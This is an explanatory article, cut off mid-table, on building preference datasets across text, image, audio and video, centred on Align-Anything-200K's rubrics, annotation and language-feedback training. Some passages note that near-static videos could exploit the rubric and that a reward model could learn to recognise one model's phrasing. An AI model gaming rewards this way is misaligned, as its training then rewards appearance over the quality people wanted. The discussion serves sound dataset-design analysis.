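# Building preference datasets that span text, images, audio and video

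## What a preference dataset for several modalities contains

A preference dataset is a collection of comparisons. Each record holds a prompt, two responses to it, and a label that marks the response a judge preferred. Developers use these records late in an AI model's training, when it can already produce text, pictures or sound, to steer it towards the outputs people want. The best-known method for doing this is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. It is appealing partly because comparisons are often easier to collect than expert examples, as Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023) point out in *Direct Preference Optimization*. This is probably even more true outside text. Few people could produce a convincing recording of rain on a tin roof, but most can tell which of two recordings is more convincing.

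### Modalities and task codes

A modality is a kind of medium: text, image, audio or video. An any-to-any model can take in and produce any mix of these. *Align Anything* (Ji, Zhou and colleagues, 2024) calls this an all-modality model.

For most systems, the term still describes an aim. Google DeepMind promises on its *Gemini Omni* page to "create anything from anything", starting with video. Reka's *Rho-1* (2026) understands and generates text, images and video in a single neural network, but Reka does not list audio. *Toward Native Multimodal Modeling* (An, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tabulates recent models by their inputs and outputs, and no model in its table produces all four modalities.

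Most preference data covers one combination of input and output modalities at a time. Researchers name each combination with a task code, in which T stands for text, I for image, A for audio and V for video. A "2" separates the input letters from the output letters, so T2I means text input and image output.

| Code | Input | Output | Everyday example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | text | text | Asking for a polite email to a landlord about a broken boiler |
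| TI2T | text, image | text | Photographing a washing-machine dial and asking which setting suits wool |
| TV2T | text, video | text | Uploading a clip of a tennis serve and asking what is wrong with it |
| TA2T | text, audio | text | Playing a recording of birdsong and asking which bird it is |
| T2I | text | image | Asking for a birthday card with a fox on a bicycle |
| T2V | text | video | Asking for a short clip of a paper boat drifting down a gutter |
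| T2A | text | audio | Asking for the sound of rain on a tin roof |
| TI2I | text, image | image | Sending a holiday photo and asking for an empty beach behind the family |
| TI2TI | text, image | text, image | Sending a photo of a half-built shelf and asking for illustrated next steps |
| T2VA | text | video with sound | Asking for a clip of a kettle that whistles as it boils |

Tasks that output only text, apart from T2T, are usually called understanding tasks, because the difficulty lies in interpreting the image, video or audio. Tasks that output an image, video or audio are generation tasks.

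### One complete record

Here is an invented record for a text-to-audio (T2A) task. A judge scores each response from 0 to 3 on named aspects, called rubric dimensions. The dimensions and the scale follow the scheme of Ji and colleagues. The prompt is: "Steady rain on a tin roof. Halfway through, a dog barks twice in the distance." Two models each produced a ten-second clip.

| Field | Clip 1 | Clip 2 |
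|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 2 | 2 |
| Rule conformity | 3 | 1 |
| Information richness | 2 | 2 |
| Aesthetics | 2 | 3 |
| Audio consistency | 3 | 1 |
| Critique | The patter on metal is convincing and never breaks off. Only one bark is audible, and there is a faint hiss throughout. | The recording is clean and has both barks, but the dog sounds very close. The rain cuts out under each bark. |
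| Refinement | Add a second bark soon after the first and remove the hiss. | Keep the rain going under the barks and move the dog further away. |
| Overall choice | Preferred | |

Prompt adherence is how closely the clip matches the request. Rule conformity covers logic and physics, and clip 2 loses points on it because rain does not stop when a dog barks. Information richness is the amount of relevant detail. For audio, aesthetics means sound quality, and audio consistency means that the sound develops smoothly over time. The critique describes a response's strengths and faults, and the refinement suggests how to improve it. Ji and colleagues call the two together language feedback.

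The overall choice involves a trade-off, because clip 1 lacks a bark that the prompt asked for, and a judge who cared most about the dog could reasonably have chosen clip 2. Someone who later sees only the label "clip 1" cannot tell why the judge chose it. One remedy is to record the standard, as *Omni-Reward* (Jin, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) does by adding a criterion, a sentence that states how to compare the two responses to a particular prompt. If the criterion is "the clip should contain exactly two barks", the correct label for the same two clips is clip 2. The paper's test set also allows a third label, for a tie.

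### How a model learns from the choice

The simplest training methods ignore most of this record. They need the prompt, the preferred response and the rejected one, which together form a preference pair. They also need a rule that connects scores to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which statisticians also use to rate players from the results of their matches:

P(y₁ preferred to y₂ given x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

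Here x is the prompt, y₁ and y₂ are the responses, and r(x, y) is the score of a response. The logistic function σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a probability. Suppose clip 1 scores 1.2 and clip 2 scores 0.4. The difference is 0.8, and σ(0.8) is about 0.69, so the formula predicts that a judge will choose clip 1 about 69% of the time. Equal scores give 50%, and a difference of 2 gives about 88%.

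The prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both leaves it at 69%. Rafailov and colleagues state as a general lemma that two sets of scores predict the same choices if they differ only by a fixed amount for each prompt. Comparing rain clips only with other rain clips, and fox pictures only with other fox pictures, therefore cannot establish whether a good clip deserves a higher score than a good picture, however many comparisons there are.

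A reward model learns to produce these scores. During training, each pair adds a penalty of −log σ(r(x, preferred) − r(x, rejected)). In the example, the penalty is 0.37 if the judge chose clip 1 and 1.17 if the judge chose clip 2. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total penalty. Developers then use the scores as rewards to train the model that generates responses, with a second penalty that keeps that model close to its starting point.

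Direct preference optimization (DPO), introduced by Rafailov and colleagues, needs no separate reward model. It trains the generating model to raise the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, measuring both against a fixed reference copy of the model. In the penalty above, DPO replaces the score r with a constant times the logarithm of a ratio: the response's probability under the model being trained, divided by its probability under the reference copy.

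Rafailov and colleagues tested DPO only on text, with models of up to 6 billion parameters. Ji and colleagues describe both routes as independent of modality, and this is true of the formula, which applies to two videos as easily as to two sentences. Using it in practice takes some extra work. Many image generators are diffusion models, which form a picture by removing noise step by step, and researchers have developed adapted versions for them, such as Diffusion-DPO.

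### Why pairs do not simply carry over

Judges react to different faults in each medium, even if the formula is the same, so a dataset of still pictures contains no judgements about the faults specific to video, audio or mixed responses. In a video of someone walking, the legs can swap places between frames even when every frame looks perfect. Ji and colleagues therefore score text-to-video responses on temporal consistency (smooth transitions between frames), content coherence (scenes that belong together) and motion naturalness (movement that obeys physics). Audio can have hiss, distortion or a sudden jump in tone, and for speech An and colleagues add intelligibility, rhythm and intonation, and likeness to the intended speaker. A mixed response can fail even when each part is good, for instance when the text mentions six screws and the picture shows four.

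Jin and colleagues measured how much carries over by training MiniCPM-o-2.6, an open model that accepts text, images and audio, as a reward model on different selections of pairs. The table gives the percentage of test pairs on which the model's prediction matched the human label, with ties allowed.

| Training pairs | T2T | TV2T | TA2T | T2I | T2V | T2A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.4 | 61.0 | 60.5 | 47.4 | 39.7 | 21.9 |
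| T2T only | 74.3 | 66.4 | 69.8 | 45.4 | 43.9 | 56.0 |
| T2I and T2V only | 52.3 | 51.5 | 59.4 | 58.9 | 64.8 | 56.9 |
| T2T, TI2T, T2I and T2V | 75.3 | 68.9 | 70.6 | 58.4 | 64.1 | 64.0 |

Training on text pairs alone lowered the model's accuracy on images by two points, though a difference that small could be noise. Training on image and video pairs alone lowered its accuracy on text by nine points. Comparisons with the untrained model in the top row need some caution, because it answered a written question, whereas the trained versions produced scores and Jin and colleagues then chose the cut-off for ties that gave the highest accuracy. It is safer to compare the trained versions with each other, and those gaps are large. The version trained on text is 22 points ahead on T2T, and the version trained on images and video is 21 points ahead on T2V.

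Text pairs did help the model judge written answers about videos and recordings, presumably because a clear and correct answer reads much the same whatever the question was about. The version trained on the full mixture reached 64% on generated audio with no audio pairs in its training data. Across the many models that Jin and colleagues tested, accuracy on one understanding task also correlated closely with accuracy on another, mostly at 0.8 to 0.9 for text, image and video. For image, video and 3D generation, the correlations were mostly between 0.7 and 0.8. The sharpest divide in these results is between judging written answers and judging generated pictures or video, so a builder with only text pairs should expect trouble mainly with the latter.

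### The five steps of building a dataset

Whatever the modality, a builder has to get through the same five steps.

1. Find prompts. Most builders start from existing datasets. For TI2T, TV2T and TA2T they also need the image, video or recording that the question is about.

2. Generate responses. Builders usually run the prompts through several models so that the responses differ in useful ways, but the choice of models is uneven. For their test set, Jin and colleagues could draw on 27 image generators for T2I, while all their T2A clips came from one model, Tango. The origin of the responses matters for DPO too. Rafailov and colleagues prefer pairs that the starting model itself produced, and when that model is unavailable they first train a substitute on the preferred responses, to reduce the mismatch.

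3. Pair the responses. Four responses to one prompt give six possible pairs, and the pairs are not equally useful. Under the Bradley–Terry penalty, the push that a pair gives to the scores is σ(r(x, rejected) − r(x, preferred)). That is 0.5 when the two scores are equal and only 0.02 once the preferred response leads by 4, so a model soon has little left to learn from an easy pair. Hard pairs, whose responses are close in quality, go on teaching for longer. They are also the ones on which judges are most likely to disagree.

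4. Judge the pairs. People, models or both choose the better response, and may also score rubric dimensions or write critiques. The work involved depends heavily on the medium. The videos in Jin and colleagues' TV2T test last 207 seconds on average, and a careful judge has to watch one before comparing two short answers about it.

5. Check the judgements. A common measure is the agreement rate, the share of pairs on which two judges choose the same response. Two judges who tossed coins would agree half the time, so 60% is a much weaker result than it sounds. Jin and colleagues had three annotators label each test pair. They removed 23% of the samples because the criteria were too vague or too specific, and another 15% because the annotators disagreed. Removing disputed pairs makes the labels more reliable, but it probably also removes many of the hard pairs.

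### What existed before late 2024

Until late 2024, builders had taken these steps mostly for text and images, and usually for one task at a time. UltraFeedback supplied comparisons of written answers. For T2I, Pick-a-Pic and HPD v2 recorded which of several generated pictures people preferred, and HPD v2 held 798,000 comparisons. For TI2T, much of the work addressed hallucination, where a model confidently describes things that the picture does not show. LLaVA-RLHF asked people to choose between two answers, while RLHF-V asked annotators to mark the false passages. Far less preference data existed for video and audio. Ji and colleagues name LLaVA-Hound and SafeSora for video and Audio-Alpaca for audio, all three limited to a choice between two responses, and describe other work on preferences in these media as scarce. An and colleagues, writing in 2026, still call the preference datasets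 for generated audio and speech "emerging". Ji and colleagues built Align-Anything-200K to bring all four modalities into one dataset with a common scoring scheme.

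## Align-Anything-200K: prompts, responses and scoring across eight tasks

Ji and colleagues published Align-Anything-200K in December 2024. Most of them work at Peking University, with partners at the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence, Huawei, Baichuan and Alibaba. They call it the first human preference dataset to span text, images, audio and video, and report 200,000 annotations across eight tasks. The table lists the tasks by size, with the collections that supplied the prompts and the models that produced the responses.

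| Task | Share | Prompt sources | Response models |
|---|---|---|---|
| TI2T | 21.0% | RLHF-V, ShareGPT4V, ART500K, MovieNet, LLaVA-Instruct-150K | Llama 3.2-Vision-11B, LLaVA-v1.5-7B, LLaVA-v1.6-Vicuna-13B, GPT-4o |
| TA2T | 16.4% | WavCaps, GigaSpeech, OpenAQA, MusicCaps | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-Audio-7B |
| T2T | 16.2% | UltraFeedback, PKU-SafeRLHF, Evol-Instruct | UltraLM, WizardLM, Alpaca-7B, Alpaca2-7B, Alpaca3-8B, Llama 2 Chat (7B, 13B and 70B) |
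| T2I | 16.1% | HPD v2, Pick-a-Pic v2, MS COCO, DiffusionDB | Stable Diffusion XL, Stable Diffusion 2.1, FLUX.1-schnell, Chameleon-7B |
| TI2TI | 14.5% | RLHF-V, LLaVA-Instruct-150K | Chameleon-7B |
| T2A | 6.1% | WavCaps, Audio-Alpaca, AudioCaps | AudioLDM 2-large, Tango 2, Stable Audio Open 1.0 |
| TV2T | 5.0% | BDD100K, Ego4D, NExT-QA, Panda-70M, ShareGPT4Video | Gemini 1.5 Pro, Qwen2-VL-7B |
| T2V | 4.7% | VidProM, Mixkit, ShareGPT4Video | CogVideoX-5B, CogVideo, Open-Sora, Pika |

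A label such as 7B gives a model's size in billions of parameters, the values that training adjusts. Ji and colleagues count 24 source datasets and 27 models in their text, but they list 25 sources and 26 models. Mixkit, a library of stock clips, may explain the extra source.

The four tasks that involve only text and images make up 68% of the dataset, and the two video tasks together make up less than 10%. Audio accounts for 22.5%, but nearly three quarters of that consists of written answers about recordings, which leaves only 6.1% of the dataset for someone who wants to improve a sound generator.

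### From an old caption to a new prompt

Two of the sources, VidProM and DiffusionDB, contain prompts that people typed into video and image generators. Five others, UltraFeedback, Pick-a-Pic, HPD v2, RLHF-V and Audio-Alpaca, are older preference datasets used here for their prompts. Most of the rest are collections of media with captions, transcripts or questions attached, such as driving footage in BDD100K, first-person video in Ego4D, films in MovieNet, paintings in ART500K and speech in GigaSpeech. WavCaps appears under two tasks because its recordings can be the subject of questions (TA2T) and its captions can be turned into requests for new recordings (T2A).

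Ji and colleagues first screened the prompts and accompanying media. They then rewrote the prompts using multimodal models, namely OpenAI's GPT-4o, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and Qwen2-Audio. The rewriting follows the dimensions on which judges will later score the responses. It emphasizes change over time for video and sound quality for audio.

Suppose a source caption reads, "A heron catches a fish in a shallow river." Almost any video of a heron in a river with a fish somewhere in the frame would match it. A rewritten version might read, "A grey heron stands still in a shallow river in early morning light. After a few seconds it strikes at the water, lifts out a small silver fish and swallows it. The camera does not move." The new prompt specifies the order of events, the rough length of a pause and a fixed camera, all of which a judge can check.

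The method can produce prompts that are too detailed for weaker generators to follow. In a separate experiment in the same paper, Ji and colleagues had language models write instructions for image, audio and video generators. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote more detailed instructions than open models did, down to the timing of events. These worked well with stronger generators, but weaker ones could not follow the sequence and lost important content, and they produced better results from the open models' vaguer instructions. One of the weaker generators was CogVideoX-2B, a smaller version of the CogVideoX-5B that supplied videos for the dataset. Some of the rewritten T2V prompts were therefore probably too hard for the models that had to answer them. When neither video gets the timing right, the judge has to choose on other grounds, such as looks, so the timing in the prompt doesn't affect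 the label.

Rewriting also makes the prompts less like what people type. A person who wants a heron video will often write only five words. A dataset full of long, specific requests contains little evidence about which of two videos people prefer when their prompts leave most details open.

Using popular sources also makes one test of the trained image generator less independent. HPD v2 supplies prompts for T2I, and its makers used the same data to train HPS v2, a model that scores images. Ji and colleagues use HPS v2 as one of their two measures of the image generator after training.

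### How few models stand behind some comparisons

Ji and colleagues do not explain how they paired the responses, so it is unclear how often a pair contains responses from two different models. The number of models still limits how many combinations are possible. The eight T2T models allow 28 different pairings, though all eight descend from Meta's Llama family. Four models allow six pairings, three allow three, and two allow one.

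For TV2T and TA2T, the one match-up is between Gemini 1.5 Pro, Google's leading model for much of 2024, and a small open Qwen model. If Gemini wrote the better answer in 80% of the pairs, a reward model that had learnt only to recognise Gemini's phrasing would predict 80% of the labels correctly, but it would do no better than chance on two answers from the same model. Test pairs from the same two models would not expose the problem, because recognising Gemini's phrasing works on them too. A builder can look for it by testing on pairs in which one model wrote both answers, or on answers from a model that does not appear in the training data.

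TI2TI has the opposite weakness, because every response comes from a modified copy of one model, Chameleon-7B, which Meta built to treat text and images as one sequence of symbols. Meta had not released the version that can generate images, so Ji and colleagues trained the public one further on LAION-Art, a large set of captioned pictures, to give it that ability. Since both responses in a pair come from the same model, a reward model can't learn to score them by recognizing which model produced them. But if Chameleon makes some mistake every time, the mistake appears in both responses, and the labels carry no information about it.

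Pairs from the starting model suit DPO, so these were a good fit for Ji and colleagues, who went on to train the same Chameleon-7B. But the pairs are a poor basis for a reward model that has to judge interleaved text-and-image responses from other systems.

T2I and T2V look better, with four models each, but the models differ widely in age. CogVideo is the predecessor of CogVideoX-5B, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 is much older than FLUX.1-schnell. Many of the pairs that match an older model with a newer one were probably easy to judge. Pairs from models of similar strength are likely to be more useful, and a builder who knows which model produced each response could give them more weight.

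### The rubric, task by task

A judge scores every response on prompt adherence, rule conformity and information richness, whatever the medium. Each task also has one to four scoring dimensions of its own.

| Tasks | Added dimensions | Total |
|---|---|---|
| T2T, TI2T, TA2T, TV2T | Clarity | 4 |
| T2I | Aesthetics | 4 |
| T2A | Aesthetics, audio consistency | 5 |
| TI2TI | Clarity, aesthetics, cross-modal consistency | 6 |
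| T2V | Aesthetics, temporal consistency, content coherence, motion naturalness | 7 |

Clarity covers coherence, language and grammar. Cross-modal consistency means the text and the image in a response agree in content, style and message. For images and video, aesthetics includes lighting, colour harmony, richness of detail and the emotional effect on the viewer.

Applying the definitions takes some judgment. For rule conformity, judges count only the principles that apply to the scenario in the prompt. If the prompt asks for a dragon, for example, the dragon may fly, but it should still cast a shadow on the correct side.

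Some familiar faults have no dimension of their own, including hallucination, the main concern of earlier TI2T datasets. A response that mentions a cat that isn't in the image loses points for prompt adherence, because that dimension includes relevance to the image, video or recording in the prompt. The same small score also covers every other way of missing the request, so a builder who cares mainly about hallucination would want to score it separately.

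Ji and colleagues' rubric measures only how well a response follows instructions and doesn't score harm. This is odd because they draw T2T prompts from the text dataset described in *PKU-SafeRLHF* (2025), which has 166,800 preference records, some with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness. If a prompt asks for something dangerous, a polite refusal would lose points on prompt adherence and information richness. A judge who thinks the refusal is right can express that only in the overall choice.

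Thorough answers score higher on information richness, which may favour long answers even where a short one would serve the reader better. For images and videos, detail counts twice, because richness of detail is also part of aesthetics.

The judge adds a reason for each score. Ji and colleagues say these reasons make the labels considerably more consistent, though they give no figure for the effect of the reasons alone. Because the scale has only four levels, from 0 to 3, two good videos can easily get a 2 on every dimension and still differ in a way most viewers would notice.

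*AIGV Assessor* (2025), which concerns AI-generated video, supports keeping a direct comparison alongside the scores. When viewers rate closely matched, high-quality videos one at a time, the average scores are often nearly the same, and individual ratings are inconsistent because people's standards differ. Viewers are more consistent when they compare two videos directly. Align-Anything includes both scores and an overall choice between the two responses, but Ji and colleagues give no formula for converting one into the other.

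### One pair of videos through the rubric

This example uses the heron prompt to show how the two kinds of judgement fit together and how they can conflict. The videos, scores and reasons below are invented. Suppose two of the four T2V models have each produced a clip a few seconds long.

In video 1, a beautifully lit heron stands in mist. Small ripples pass its legs and it turns its head slightly, but it never strikes. In video 2, the heron waits, strikes, lifts out a fish and swallows it. As it swallows, its neck stretches like rubber and the fish slides through the side of its closed beak.

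| Dimension | Video 1 | Reason | Video 2 | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt adherence | 1 | Right bird, river and light, but no strike and no fish | 3 | Every event appears, in the right order |
| Rule conformity | 3 | Nothing impossible happens | 1 | The fish passes through solid beak |
| Information richness | 1 | Very little happens | 2 | Shows the whole catch, with a plain background |
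| Aesthetics | 3 | Fine light and detail | 2 | Pleasant but rather flat |
| Temporal consistency | 3 | Smooth throughout | 2 | Brightness flickers just before the strike |
| Content coherence | 2 | One scene, but it leads nowhere | 3 | Each event follows from the last |
| Motion naturalness | 3 | Ripples and head movement look real | 1 | The neck stretches |
| Sum | 16 | | 14 | |

Video 1 leads by two points, but only video 2 shows a heron catching a fish, as the prompt asked. The overall choice depends on whether a judge gives more weight to following the prompt or to the heron's rubbery neck in video 2.

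This conflict is likely to be common in video. *McSc* (2025), a paper on training video generators from preferences, reports a strong negative correlation between how much a video moves and its static visual quality. The Align-Anything rubric makes that easy to exploit. A nearly motionless clip can earn full marks on rule conformity, aesthetics, temporal consistency and motion naturalness, which are worth 12 of the 21 points, because so little in it can go wrong. The rubric has no dimension for the amount of motion, so such a clip loses points mainly on prompt adherence and information richness, and perhaps a little on content coherence.

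Rule conformity and motion naturalness both refer to physical laws, so a single physical fault can also lower a video's score twice. A strict judge could mark video 2 down under each for the same stretched neck. The sum in the table assumes that the seven scores have equal weight, and anyone combining them would have to choose weights. Picking winners by the plain sum would risk training a video generator to produce videos with little motion.

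Training on the overall choice alone avoids this difficulty. The documentation for align-anything, the dataset's software library, includes code that prepares a TI2T pair for training. The code reads the question, image, two responses and overall choice, then sorts the responses into better and worse. It skips the pair if the choice is neither 1 nor 2. Treating a T2V pair the same way would keep the verdict "video 2" and drop all fourteen scores and their reasons.

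### People and models as joint judges

Ji and colleagues had people and models label the pairs together, following a procedure from PKU-SafeRLHF. GPT-4o helped with text and images, and Gemini 1.5 Pro with audio and video. The team chose these models, both now old, because they thought no others at the time produced better annotations for those media. The judges also wrote a critique and a suggested refinement for each response.

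Ji and colleagues do not state what share of the labels people gave without a model's help, or how often a person overruled a model. This matters a lot in joint labelling, because a person who sees a model's score first may simply accept it, especially after dozens of videos in a day. The label then reflects the model's judgement rather than the person's.

In three tasks, which make up 42.4% of the dataset, the model that helped to label the responses had also written some of them. GPT-4o is one of the four response models for TI2T, and Gemini 1.5 Pro is one of the two for both TA2T and TV2T. Both models also rewrote prompts, so for a single clip, Gemini may have rewritten the question, written one of the two answers and scored both. A model could well favour answers in its own style, and Ji and colleagues report no test for this. The simplest test would be to have people alone label a sample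 of these pairs and check whether Gemini's answers win less often.

Ji and colleagues compared the model judges with people by drawing 100 pairs from each task and having 10 annotators make the same comparisons. These covered the three shared dimensions, the dimensions specific to each task and the overall choice. Models and people agreed less on tasks that involve images, audio or video than on text alone. The models did well on some of the task-specific dimensions, and Ji and colleagues conclude that AI can partly replace human judgement.

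That reading is reasonable, with two qualifications. First, if a model and a person would agree on 70% of all pairs in a task, a random sample of 100 will usually show agreement between 61% and 79%, so small differences between tasks mean little. Second, the models account for only part of the decline. People also agreed with each other less outside text, down to about 59% on T2A, and a model can't consistently match human judgments when people disagree.

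Even so, the pattern is inconvenient for anyone building such a dataset. Long recordings and videos take people the most time to judge, so a model's help saves the most work on them, but Ji and colleagues found this help less reliable for these formats.

Forty-five annotators, whom Ji and colleagues describe as experienced, did the human annotation. The researchers acknowledge that the group lacks diversity and may not represent people's preferences well. They plan to recruit a more varied group through platforms such as Amazon Mechanical Turk, where people do small online tasks for pay. An institutional review board, which examines research involving people, approved the data collection.

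A narrow group of annotators probably harms some dimensions more than others. Most people, wherever they grew up, will agree that a fish should not pass through a beak. Taste in lighting, music or a speaking voice varies far more, so aesthetics scores deserve the most caution. Someone building for a particular audience could ask a few dozen of its members to relabel a sample of T2I, T2V and T2A pairs and see how many choices change.

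### What the public release contains

The public version of Align-Anything-200K has fewer rows than its name suggests. Ji and colleagues released the preference data on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and datasets. As of February 2025, the listing showed 85,600 rows after an update on 23 December 2024, or 43% of 200,000.

The 85,600 rows and 200,000 annotations could still in principle describe the same data, because each row in the TI2T loading code holds one pair, and a pair can carry many annotations. But no obvious way of counting gives 200,000. Counting each response separately gives 171,200, and counting every dimension score gives at least about 685,000, since each response should have four or more. The public release may also hold only part of the dataset described in the paper.

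Ji and colleagues wrote in the paper that they wanted to expand the dataset to millions of items. Their project news up to April 2025 includes new training methods, tutorials and support for other hardware, but no larger set of preference pairs. If the release has the same mix of tasks as the full dataset, its 85,600 rows include about 18,000 TI2T pairs and only about 4,000 T2V pairs. Anyone training on one task should count the pairs for that task in the current version, because the total doesn't show how many there are.

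Align-Anything-200K is also easy to confuse with Align-Anything-Instruction-100K, another dataset from the align-anything project. This is a set of 105,333 text questions, each with one answer, which GPT-4 helped to refine and annotate. It contains no comparisons, so it cannot be used to train a reward model by the method described earlier. The same Hugging Face collection has a Chinese counterpart of similar size and another instruction set for TI2T. The combined row count of the Align-Anything datasets is therefore a poor measure of how much preference data they contain.

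Ji and colleagues licensed the dataset under CC BY-NC 4.0, a Creative Commons licence that lets others share and adapt it for non-commercial purposes if they give credit. The code has the more permissive Apache 2.0 licence. A company could therefore use the training code in a commercial product, but would need separate permission to use the dataset that way.

By May 2025, the code supported DPO for all eight tasks, but its support for reward-model training was complete only for the five whose output includes text. Ji and colleagues ran training experiments on TI2T, T2I, TI2TI, TV2T and TA2T. They did not train a video or audio generator on the T2V or T2A pairs, so their results do not show whether the seven-dimension video rubric leads to better videos.

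## Align-Anything-200K: what written critiques add to binary choices

Ji and colleagues give two reasons for adding language feedback to the scores and choices in Align-Anything-200K. A critique can name a particular fault instead of only ranking the responses. Critiques are also written in words whatever the medium, so one training method can use comments on pictures, recordings and text. Results were better with the feedback in both an agreement test and a series of training experiments, although neither isolates what the words contribute.

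### How annotators write the feedback

People and models write the feedback for each response in four steps. They define the scope of the critique, write the critique, suggest refinements, and combine the results into one text.

For the second heron video, the scope might be the order of events and the bird's movement. The critique could read, "The bird waits, strikes and swallows in the right order, but its neck stretches like rubber and the fish passes through the closed beak." The refinement would be, "Keep the neck the same length, and open the beak before the fish goes in." The final step joins these into a single set of instructions for improving the video.

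Each critique describes one response, so two accurate critiques may not settle which heron video is better, and annotators still have to choose.

Critics also need some sense of what a normal fault looks like. *HelpSteer3* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) collected critiques of text responses from more than 7,000 annotators. They could read both responses before finalising either critique, which kept them from being too harsh about minor faults. Since then, MM-RLHF has used critiques written by people, while Omni-Preference has used rationales written by models.

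### Agreement with and without feedback

Ji and colleagues also measured how often people agreed with each other, using the same 100 pairs per task and 10 annotators as in their comparison of models with people. The table gives the agreement rates in per cent.

| Task | Without feedback | With feedback | Rise in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| T2T | 73.2 ± 2.1 | 74.1 ± 1.2 | 0.9 |
| TI2T | 62.5 ± 7.3 | 70.5 ± 3.4 | 8.0 |
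| T2I | 63.2 ± 6.3 | 69.2 ± 2.2 | 6.0 |
| TI2TI | 62.7 ± 7.7 | 68.3 ± 2.1 | 5.6 |
| TV2T | 62.1 ± 5.7 | 67.2 ± 1.8 | 5.1 |
| T2V | 60.8 ± 4.6 | 65.8 ± 1.2 | 5.0 |
| TA2T | 61.8 ± 6.9 | 68.6 ± 2.4 | 6.8 |
| T2A | 58.7 ± 5.8 | 64.3 ± 1.7 | 5.6 |

Without feedback, agreement on plain text is at least ten percentage points higher than on any other task. Choosing at random would produce 50% agreement, and the annotators of generated audio were only 17% of the way from there to perfect agreement. Feedback raised that to 29% of the way but made almost no difference on plain text.

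Ji and colleagues do not explain the ± figures, which probably show how much agreement varied between annotators. Agreement rose in all eight tasks, and by at least five points in seven of them, so sampling noise is unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

The annotators may have judged better, since someone who reads "the rain cuts out under each bark" will listen for the gap. If one clip in every T2A pair is better and each annotator independently picks it with probability q, two annotators agree with probability q² + (1 − q)². By this formula, the rise in agreement from 58.7% to 64.3% means that annotators went from picking the better clip 71% of the time to 77%.

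But the text may have steered everyone towards the same answer. Suppose the feedback led all ten annotators to the same choice on 14% of the pairs, whether or not that choice was right, and they judged the rest as before. Agreement would again rise from 58.7% to 64.3%, without anyone's judgement improving.

The paper does not separate these explanations, or make clear whether the annotators in the second condition read the same ready-made feedback or each wrote their own. A shared text could not have steered them if they wrote their own, but this is a serious possibility if they read feedback that GPT-4o or Gemini 1.5 Pro had helped to write.

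A study of another task shows that model suggestions can strongly steer annotators. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025) recruited 410 annotators to label themes in quotes from community conversations, and showed some of them a language model's suggested labels. When the suggestions were already highlighted, the share of suggested labels applied by all five of a quote's annotators rose from 8% to 38%. When the suggestions appeared as text, the number of quotes labelled "basing decisions on data" rose from 4 to 19. Annotators who saw suggestions felt more confident but worked no faster. Schroeder and colleagues point out that showing several annotators the same suggestions inherently raises their measured reliability.

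Those annotators were crowdworkers doing a deliberately ambiguous task, and the suggestions were complete answers. A critique only hints at an answer, so it probably has less influence.

Some evidence also suggests that careful reading improves agreement. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) examines how people read text responses before choosing between them. Annotators who agreed were more likely to have re-read, while those who disagreed were more likely to have gone back and forth between the responses at least twice. The link between annotators' stated reasons and their agreement narrowly missed statistical significance. These are correlations, and the re-readers may just have been more conscientious. Still, anyone writing a critique must go back to the response, so it is plausible that writing feedback improves judgement, and less plausible that reading someone else's feedback does.

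A builder could test whether annotators are being steered by giving some of them a critique that favours the response most people had rejected, then checking whether they choose that response. A simpler precaution is to have each annotator choose once before seeing the feedback and once after, and to keep both choices. Without a check like these, a rise in agreement is weak evidence that the labels have improved.

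### From critiques to training pairs

Standard training methods need preference pairs, so they cannot use a written critique directly. Ji and colleagues work around this with learning from language feedback (LLF). It draws on Constitutional AI, an earlier method in which a text model criticises and rewrites its own responses according to written principles.

LLF begins by training a feedback model, which starts as a copy of the model that the developer wants to improve. Its training data consist of prompts x, responses y and the feedback c that annotators wrote. Training minimises the cross-entropy loss:

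L(φ) = −E[log P_φ(c | x, y)]

Here φ is the feedback model's parameters, P_φ(c | x, y) is the probability it assigns to the annotator's exact text, and E is the average over the dataset. The model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, so the loss for a critique is the sum of the losses for its tokens. If the annotator's next word was "feta", it adds 0.69 to the loss if the model assigned it a probability of 0.5, and 3.0 if the probability was 0.05. The loss weights "feta" and "the" equally, even when the whole critique depends on the word "feta".

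The original model then answers a prompt, the feedback model comments on the answer, and the original model answers again using the comments. The new response becomes the preferred one in a pair, and the first becomes the rejected one. The developer can then use the pairs for DPO or to train a reward model as usual.

Suppose the prompt is the question "What can I cook for two?" with a photo of an open fridge containing five eggs, a bag of spinach and half an onion. The original model suggests a spinach and feta omelette. The feedback model writes, "An omelette suits two people, but there is no feta in the photo, and the answer gives no quantities. Leave out the feta, use the onion and say how many eggs." On its second attempt, the original model suggests frying the half onion, wilting the spinach and adding four beaten eggs. The training pair consists of the photo and question, the onion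 omelette as the preferred response and the feta omelette as the rejected one. The pair does not include the critique, so the model has to learn to give the better answer without it.

If the photo did show feta in a plain white packet and the feedback model missed it, the same process would produce a worse answer and still label it as preferred. Ji and colleagues describe no step for checking that the second response is better. In *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of language feedback, Tayal, Sharma and colleagues (2026) warn of a related problem, that models trained directly on critiques may learn to follow them even when the critiques are wrong.

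The "revision" in LLF is strictly a second attempt, because in Ji and colleagues' formula the original model receives the prompt and the feedback but not its own first response. Their appendix says that the part of the feedback added to the prompt is the refinement. The experiments therefore test suggestions for improvement more directly than they test criticism.

Tayal and colleagues arrange training methods by how much of the feedback's wording they keep, from full critiques down to a single preference label. LLF spans this range because its feedback model learns from every word, while DPO uses only which of two responses won. Part of the case for critiques over binary labels is therefore that critiques can help produce better binary labels.

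### Training results on the models of 2024

Ji and colleagues tested LLF on five open models that are now more than two years old. For each model, they compared training on the dataset's own binary pairs with training on an equal number of LLF pairs, under the same training settings. They used both DPO and proximal policy optimization (PPO), the standard algorithm for training a model on a reward model's scores. The table shows each model's starting score and the change after training.

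| Task and test | Model | Start | DPO | DPO + LLF | PPO | PPO + LLF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
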